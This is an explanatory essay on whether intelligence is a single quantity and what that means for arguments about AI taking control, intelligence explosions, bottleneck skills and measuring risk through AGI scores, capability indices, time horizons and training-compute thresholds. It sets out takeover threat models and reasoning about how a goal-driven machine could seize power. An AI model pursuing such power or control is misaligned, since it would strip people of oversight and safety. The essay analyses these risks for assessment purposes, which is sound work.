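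Some problems need more than thinking, though. Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone can solve any problem "thinkism". He argues that even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Pinker agrees that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science as much.

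Pinker adds that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra bit of length doubles the number of theories, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about 10 bits longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson answers that the fast Einstein wouldn't search blindly, because it would have all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. That seems right, but the fast Einstein would still need experiments. MIRI concedes that building a particle accelerator could hold up a fast machine and give people more time to monitor it.

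Yudkowsky and Soares also accept much of Davis's criticism. On another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, titled "Is 'intelligence' a simple scalar quantity?", they answer "No." They agree that AI progress can run into bottlenecks and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But human intelligence also has limits, and it was still enough to put people on the moon.

Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Aaronson points out that human brains are limited by having to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy. There was also no selection pressure for skill at algebraic number theory. So there is probably plenty of room above human level, in many dimensions. But this does not show which skills AI systems will acquire, or whether those skills will bring them power.

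### Would a capable machine question its goals?

Müller and Cannon's objection is about goals. They ask how a very good Go-playing program could become dangerous. An ordinary Go program has no information about the world outside the board. To work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, it would have to consider the situation outside the game. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

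They argue that a system that could do this could also ask whether winning at Go is worth killing anyone for. It seems arbitrary to assume that it can have the first kind of thought but not the second. So either the system is too limited to take control, or it is general enough to revise its goals.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent system could consider the question but thinks it would judge the answer by the goals it already had. If a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. He also argues that more intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false things. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" is false if their deaths do not affect its wins, so more intelligence would make the machine less likely to believe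 it. Häggström leaves open whether objective moral truths could change the machine's goals.

Müller and Cannon's objection assumes that abilities are connected, so that a mind able to plan a bank robbery will also be good at moral reflection, and that this reflection will affect what it does. That might be true if there were a single general intelligence. But if intelligence consists of many skills, it isn't arbitrary to suppose that a machine could be excellent at strategy and bad at ethics. People who reject general intelligence therefore have less reason than others to be reassured by the objection.

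Davis similarly argues that a machine needs to understand human morality to be a master manipulator, and that it is hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would then be a difficult technical problem. MIRI replies that understanding a stranger's motives does not mean acquiring them. Con artists, for example, often understand honesty very well without being honest.

Even Müller and Cannon think that a system very good at pursuing goals it never questioned could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

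### Naming the abilities instead

People who worry about AI can avoid the problems with "general intelligence" by naming the abilities they have in mind. Bostrom does this in a chapter on cognitive "superpowers", which include strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He expects a self-improving machine to prefer skills such as electrical engineering to impressionist painting, because engineering is useful for more goals.

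The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar idea to define advanced capability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An AI system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

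The simple argument then becomes:

1. A system that was much better than humans at certain skills could take control from them.
2. AI systems will become much better than humans at those skills.
3. Therefore, AI systems could take control of the world from humans.

This version does not mention intelligence or require the skills to have a common cause. The economist Robin Hanson, who is sceptical of many arguments about AI risk, thinks the worry never depended on intelligence. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, he writes that it doesn't matter much whether our successors' greater abilities come from intelligence or "raw physical power". The worry is that they could be more capable than us and have different values. Hanson sees this as an old conflict between generations that becomes sharper when the world changes faster.

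The new argument still depends on two unproven claims. One is that the skills will arrive together. A system that is brilliant at research may pose little danger if it is too bad at dealing with people to get its inventions built. But the skills could arrive together without a common cause, because AI companies have good commercial reasons to train their models in research, programming and persuasion. The skills also need not all be in one system, just as a company doesn't need an employee who can do every job. Several systems would then have to work toward the same end, though, and people might be able to prevent that.

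The other is that the skills would be enough. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability could make this look easier to prove than it is. The definition picks out tasks by the power they give, so it's nearly true by definition that a system with advanced capability could gain significant power. But significant power is much less than control of the world. Successful companies and popular politicians have significant power, and they can still lose it.

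Hanson quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who try to close this gap. They imagine machines that are better than humans at manufacturing, scientific discovery, social charisma, strategy and other things. They conclude that humans would have nothing to bargain with, because the machines could more effectively produce anything humans offered.

Machines that were better than people at everything might still gain from trading with them if the machines' time was limited. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant may still pay him to type, because her time is better spent on legal work. But trade would not protect people if the machines could take what they wanted more easily than they could buy it, or if human work paid too little to live on.

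MIRI offers a different comparison, in which someone who travelled a thousand years into the past with all the knowledge and technology they wanted might be able to gain a dominant position. But the traveller brings modern equipment as well as knowledge. A machine that knew how to build a revolutionary weapon would still need materials, factories and people willing to help, at least until it had its own robots. It would also face opponents with their own AI systems, whereas the traveller would not face a modern army.

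So the argument from named abilities is better than the simple argument, but its first premise is as much about politics and economics as about minds. The human conquest of other animals can't prove that premise, because chimpanzees never had anything like a police force or an off switch.

### The intelligence explosion

Some people expect the skills to arrive together because they think AI systems will start to improve themselves. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965, in a passage that Müller and Cannon quote. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

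Good's machine is better than people at everything, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A system that was excellent at AI research but bad at poetry could start the same process. MIRI prefers a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that makes this clear by separating two claims. The first is that systems with greater programming ability than ours would create systems with even greater programming ability. The second is that other reasoning abilities would improve too, as long as they are correlated with programming ability. MIRI lists as an open question whether those other abilities would keep up or lag far behind.

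The first claim depends on whether the work gets harder faster than the workers improve. Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to double its own research speed.

- If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, it will take 6 months, the one after that 3 months, and so on. The system would become unlimitedly fast within two years, if physical limits did not stop it first.
- If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the second will take 18 months and the third 27. Progress will slow down even though the researcher keeps getting faster.

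The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that there is little reason to expect very fast growth to last. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that a few slow steps can hold up the whole process, that physical resources are limited, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in performance.

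None of this depends on intelligence having many dimensions, because a single capacity could be just as hard to keep improving, and a narrow skill at AI research could be easy to improve.

Recent evidence suggests that the feedback has begun. In May 2026 METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

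After examining internal data, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

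If METR is right, AI assistance has more than made up for any increase in the difficulty of research, at least at one company over a fairly short period. This is evidence against the view that ideas are already getting harder to find too quickly for AI to help. It does not show that a second doubling will follow, or that it will come faster than the first.

Other work could also limit the gains from faster programming. If programming takes half the time in a research project, and deciding what to try and waiting for results take the other half, making the programming ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Even instant programming would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues on similar grounds that producing much more code need not speed up research by a similar amount, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.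 Vinding thinks that faster software development would soon run into limits on hardware and energy.

### From better research to better everything

A system that became excellent at AI research would not automatically become excellent at diplomacy. A jump in one skill would produce a jump in every skill at about the same time only if the improvement transferred. Otherwise the system would have to work on the other skills separately. It might do this quickly for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and slowly for diplomacy, where it could take years to find out whether a treaty was a good idea.

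Hanson's main objection concerns this step. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson says that a "local" explosion sounds like the plot of a comic book. In such an explosion, a small team finds a major improvement in the design of its AI system, and the system then improves itself so quickly that within days or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

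Hanson gives fifteen reasons for doubt, several of which concern the structure of intelligence. Brains seem to resemble cities and economies, in which a mass of useful detail matters more than the overall design. Many parts of the brain seem to contribute to each mental task, so there may be no single part that an engineer could improve. Hanson has also compared a general theory of intelligence to a general theory of "betterness". Such a theory might exist, but it probably wouldn't help much with making better cars or better tea. Critics replied that betterness is too vague for this comparison, and that many kinds of intelligent behaviour could share a mechanism that someone could improve.

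In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson said the same pattern appears in business. A new idea can give a firm a big lead in its own industry, but not in every industry at once. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage over its competitors, but that advantage was small compared with the world economy. Hanson also points out that industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who had heard that it was coming and would involve iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging it.

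Whether intelligence is one thing matters most to the argument that a small team might overtake everyone else. A team might do so if a single improvement could raise every ability. If intelligence is more like industry, which depends on many separate improvements, no team could make them all alone. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says it would be useful to see examples of big, sudden innovations that greatly improved the performance of AI systems.

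Language models are a partial example, because one training method improved performance on a wide range of tasks. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of predictions from the debate over local explosions, notes that Yudkowsky was the more sceptical of the two about Cyc, a project to build AI from a vast database of logically connected facts. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but no one company has left the others behind, which is closer to what Hanson expected. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on the ECI.

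*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's view that an AI-dominated economy is the most likely cause of the next great acceleration in world growth. He expects the transition to take roughly a decade and thinks this is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal whether the systems have the wrong goals. Someone who trusts ordinary testing less could accept everything Hanson says about the structure of intelligence and still worry about AI risk.

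### Dangers that need one skill and dangers that need many

AI could be dangerous even if intelligence has many dimensions. Whether this makes a particular danger more or less likely depends on how many skills that danger requires.

Suppose there are five dangerous skills, and AI systems have a 20% chance of acquiring each one this year. The skills could always arrive together, because they have a common cause, or they could arrive independently.

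| | Chance of acquiring all five | Chance of acquiring at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Skills always arrive together | 20% | 20% |
| Skills arrive independently | 0.03% | 67% |

If taking control of the world requires all five skills, a takeover this year is much less likely when the skills are independent. But independence makes a disaster more likely if any one skill is enough to cause it, such as the ability to design a deadly virus for someone who wants to use it. So people who think intelligence is many separate things should worry less about a sudden takeover and more about systems that are dangerous in only one way. Pinker draws a similar conclusion, and expects as many hazards as there are AI systems, each with its own remedy.

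If intelligence is many separate skills, some common predictions also become weaker. Success at mathematics is then poor evidence that a system will soon be good at manipulating people. Princeton CITP expects AI to pass people at different skills in different years, so there may be no single moment when it reaches human level. A takeover attempt might look stranger than in most stories. A commenter on *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* suggests that even very capable systems will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, and that a system attempting a huge project is bound to run into some of its weaknesses. The commenter doesn't think this eliminates the risk, since people with obvious blind spots can become very powerful.

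Independence matters less over a longer period. If the chance of acquiring each missing skill stays at 20% a year, and AI systems keep the skills they have, the chance that they will have all five after ten years is 89% if the skills arrive together and 57% if they arrive independently. Independence makes a larger difference to how much warning people get. If the dangerous skills arrive independently, there will usually be several years in which AI systems have some but not all of them, whereas if they arrive together, there is no time between the first and the last.

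## How can AI risk be assessed when abilities are uneven?

As long as AI systems have only some of the skills that a dangerous project needs, their average ability is a bad guide to whether they can complete it.

Suppose a system must succeed at all five stages of a project, and its success at one stage doesn't affect its chances at the others. Its average score is the mean of its five probabilities of success, but its chance of completing the project is their product.

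| System | Chance at each of four stages | Chance at the fifth stage | Average | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| P with a better fifth skill | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

P has the higher average, but Q is more likely to finish. P's fifth skill is a bottleneck skill, which is a skill that a larger project fails without, however strong the other skills are. If P became perfect at the other four stages, its chance of finishing would rise only from 16% to 20%. But if it became four times as likely to succeed at the fifth stage, it would be four times as likely to finish.

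This is one way a system can suddenly become dangerous without a sudden change in how it works. Someone tracking P's average would see it rise by 12 points. If the average covered 40 skills instead of five, the same improvement would raise it by only 1.5 points, which would look like a normal month's progress.

Long projects are even more sensitive to small differences in reliability. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 95% chance of completing each step would complete the whole attack 19% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would do so 72% of the time.

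The number of attempts also matters. A system with P's original 16% chance would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. This is dangerous if the project is a computer attack and nobody notices the failures. It matters less if each failure uses up months of laboratory work.

### When someone else can do the hard part

The calculation assumes that the system works alone. If a person with a 90% chance of success takes over the fifth stage, P and the helper have a 73% chance of finishing the project. The same helper raises Q's chance only from 24% to 28%. An uneven system can therefore gain far more from help than an even one. A test of the system alone may badly understate what it could do for a malicious user who has the skill it lacks. Other software can also fill the gap, for example by doing calculations that the system gets wrong.

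A system may even succeed without the skill. When chess programs began to beat grandmasters, the grandmasters probably still had better intuitions about which positions were promising, but the programs made up for it by examining vastly more moves. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs by slowly surrounding its stones, a threat that most club players would notice. The program had become superhuman without the ability to notice this threat, which people might reasonably have thought essential.

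Whether a weakness is a bottleneck depends on the AI system, the project and the help available. A weakness that would stop a system from running a laboratory on its own may hardly slow down a laboratory that uses the system.

### Human level as a threshold

The moment when AI matches humans at everything is a poor threshold for systems with uneven abilities, though people discussing AI risk often treat it as the one to prepare for. Such a system can outperform a person on a whole project while remaining worse at part of it. A person who succeeds at each of the five stages 85% of the time completes the project 44% of the time. The improved version of P completes it 65% of the time, even though it is still worse than this person at the fifth stage.

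When an AI system reaches human level at its weakest skill, it will probably be far above human level at many others. Someone who watches only for that moment may miss earlier ones, such as when AI can greatly speed up research, help with a weapon or put many people out of work. A system's lack of a human skill is reassuring only if the danger depends on that skill. A system that can't recognise sarcasm could still be very good at breaking into computers.

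Some dangers may arise only if AI is better than humans in some way. A system as good as one researcher, and just as slow and expensive, would speed up research no more than hiring one more person. Much of the effect would come from advantages over human researchers, such as the ability to run many copies quickly and cheaply.

Human level is at best a late warning of AI risk. A system that could do everything humans can would have most of the abilities people worry about, but a system with uneven abilities could have some of them earlier. People usually defend the term "human level" by saying that they need a shorthand and that most listeners roughly understand this one.

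### A score for AGI

The most prominent attempt to measure progress toward human level uses an average. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. They borrowed ten domains from the hierarchy that psychologists use for human abilities:

- general knowledge
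- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain counts for a tenth of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model, scored 58%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next.

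Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one domain make up for total failure in another. Fourati proposes a family of averages instead:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s₁ᵖ* + *s₂ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*)/*n*)^(1/*p*),

where each *s* is a score in one domain and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. If *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more, and for very negative values it is close to the lowest score. Fourati's overall measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

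| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's overall measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati also calculated what would happen if GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%, as in the example of P's fifth skill.

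The criticism of averaging is right for any project that needs all ten abilities, but few projects do. A deaf person would score zero for auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but would be no less able to do mathematics or run a company. GPT-5 was useful to programmers despite its poor memory, partly because they could give it the relevant files each time. Hendrycks and colleagues' average lets strengths offset weaknesses too much for some purposes, and Fourati's measure lets them do so too little for others.

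Fourati's exact figures also depend on how zero scores are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one in a million. Without this replacement, GPT-5's result would have been 0% instead of 16%. If Fourati had used one in a thousand, it would have been about 31%.

The score also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 got 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but it scored zero on one of that domain's five parts, adapting to changing rules. A geometric mean of the five parts would be close to zero. With a strict enough measure, someone can give almost any mind a very low score by dividing its abilities until one of the pieces is something it can't do.

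As support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that GPT-5's 24% is closer to these results than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and GPT-5 scored much higher on many other benchmarks.

These figures describe older models. Fourati later applied the method to 17 benchmarks and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and again found that models with similar average scores could differ a lot in balance. Even those newer models are several generations behind the best models of late 2026.

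### One danger at a time

Testers can avoid some of these problems by naming a danger and testing for the abilities it requires. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without better safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model improves their success. Testing people and the model together can reveal dangers that a test of the model alone would miss.

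Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reached a separate judgment about each danger:

- *Chemical and biological weapons.* Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, which is its first threshold, CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the second, CB-2.
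- *AI research.* Anthropic assessed the risk as low and the model as well below its own researchers and engineers.
- *Cybersecurity.* The model was the most capable that Anthropic had released, so the company kept a wide safety margin and blocked some harmless requests.

A model reaches the CB-2 threshold when it can replace rare experts, because Anthropic thinks the shortage of these experts is the bottleneck in developing new weapons. A model could therefore improve at many other parts of biology without getting much closer to the threshold.

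Anthropic's tests of the next version, Mythos 5.2, show how hard it can be to judge a bottleneck. Teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a scenario involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

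Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have met it. Without a definite standard, each new model can be slightly more capable than the last and still be judged to fall short. Mowshowitz doubts that these tests would detect when someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses.

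Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic had not treated a threshold for automated AI research as crossed, days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's progress. But in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

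Separate tests can also miss dangers that nobody listed and dangers that combine abilities from several domains. For example, a model might persuade an employee to reveal a password and then use it to attack a laboratory. The model could stay below the threshold in each domain and still be good enough to do both.

### Tracking a general measure

A general measure can give early warning even if nobody knows which new ability will matter. If models start to improve much faster overall, last year's tests of specific dangers may become outdated sooner than expected. This is one reason to track an index like the ECI in a risk assessment.

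Anthropic began using this method with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The company's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview scored about 161, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months.

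The size of the change in trend is much less clear. If the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth nearly doubled, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it begins one model later, growth more than quadrupled, from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. Anthropic then found that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the old trend. Opus models are a different line from Mythos, so this does not show that the jump was a fluke, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate from one model.

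An index of overall ability has the opposite weakness to a domain test. It can rise because models improved at harmless tasks, and it may barely move when a model gains the last skill a dangerous project needs.

#### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different general measure, based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Researchers often convert it to perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between four equally likely options, so lower is better.

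Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

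oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply, lists them. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the figure by altering how they train a model or format the evaluation. And a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary also gives figures for some older OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index.

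| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but ranked only third on the index. Three Claude models with similar losses also differed on the index, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

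*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat a limit based on perplexity. A model that never expects the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. It could still be extremely capable, since people can express nearly anything without that letter. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

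They still support a limit, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would slow progress and companies could improve it later. But they think other ways of slowing down would work better, partly because companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once if it ended. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

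#### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than an index, because they describe how long a task takes a person. But they are imprecise for the best models. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge such models, and had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person.

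A tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

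The larger problem for risk assessment is that a model's time horizon varies with the type of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons for other valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude. In an example from Epoch AI, an earlier generation of models succeeded at just over 40% of some simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes, but could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

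In a preliminary comparison from 2025, AI's horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter than for software, science questions or mathematics contests. A factor of 100 is less than seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, the shorter one would be about two years and three months behind. When AI is very bad at a task, people may therefore have less time to prepare for it to improve than the size of the gap suggests.

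But the slower skill has to keep improving at the same rate, and some skills may not. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker where success required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so judgment is a plausible bottleneck for automated research. In its earlier evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) similarly found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

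OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how the company's agents perform in real research, shows a similar profile. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one were independent of success on the other, an agent working alone would finish the project only about 20% of the time. But OpenAI's researchers can take over the second task, so the company can still benefit a great deal from having agents do the first.

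Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal results with time horizons extrapolated from the ECI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against using one general score to predict the length of messy real projects that AI can handle. It is weaker evidence that AI will take a long time to handle those projects, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October, and if that continues, the delay will get longer.

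### "Significant generality" in European law

Legislators need a test that companies can apply before anyone knows everything a model can do. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not give a number of tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission offered a practical test with two parts:

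1. The developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train the model.
2. The model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

A common estimate of the number of calculations used in training is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of pieces of text in the training data. A language model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion pieces of text, would therefore pass the threshold, with about 1.2 × 10²³ calculations. A model that only played chess or forecast the weather would not count as general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission can also treat a model below it as general-purpose if the model can do a wide range of tasks.

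This test is easy to apply because it counts the calculations used to train a model rather than measuring what the model can do. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold corresponds to greater abilities over time. A specialised model for designing viruses might also fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, even though it could be more dangerous than many chatbots.

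For the most powerful models, the EU combines general and specific measures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice are then expected to assess particular dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. This is sensible because a crude general measure is good enough to decide which models to examine closely, but the choice of safeguards depends on what each model can do.

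### AGI as a research goal

If risk assessment works best with specific abilities, perhaps researchers should also stop aiming for general ones. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that pursuing AGI leads to bad science and bad engineering. People who use the term often seem to agree on what they are trying to build when they do not. They also present choices about which abilities are worth having as purely technical, when these choices depend on values.

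Of the objections Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise, the one to generality itself is the most relevant to risk. They list eight things that machine-learning researchers mean by generality, such as handling many tasks, many goals or many kinds of data, or doing well on cases unlike those in training. A claim that a system is general is therefore hard to test until someone specifies which meaning is intended. They call it "generality debt" when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot for "general use" has not yet decided whether it will summarise notes or suggest doses, and these uses need very different safety tests. Engineers normally test a machine under standard operating conditions, but a machine that is supposed to do anything anywhere has no standard conditions to test it under.

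This is a good argument for asking developers to say which uses they have tested. It is less convincing as an argument against aiming for generality, since training on broad data has produced systems that beat specialised programs at many tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead of one, but suggest that researchers who want a unifying goal could choose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as hard to measure as AGI. A company that stopped talking about AGI could still sell one model for thousands of uses, so testers would still have to decide which uses to test first.
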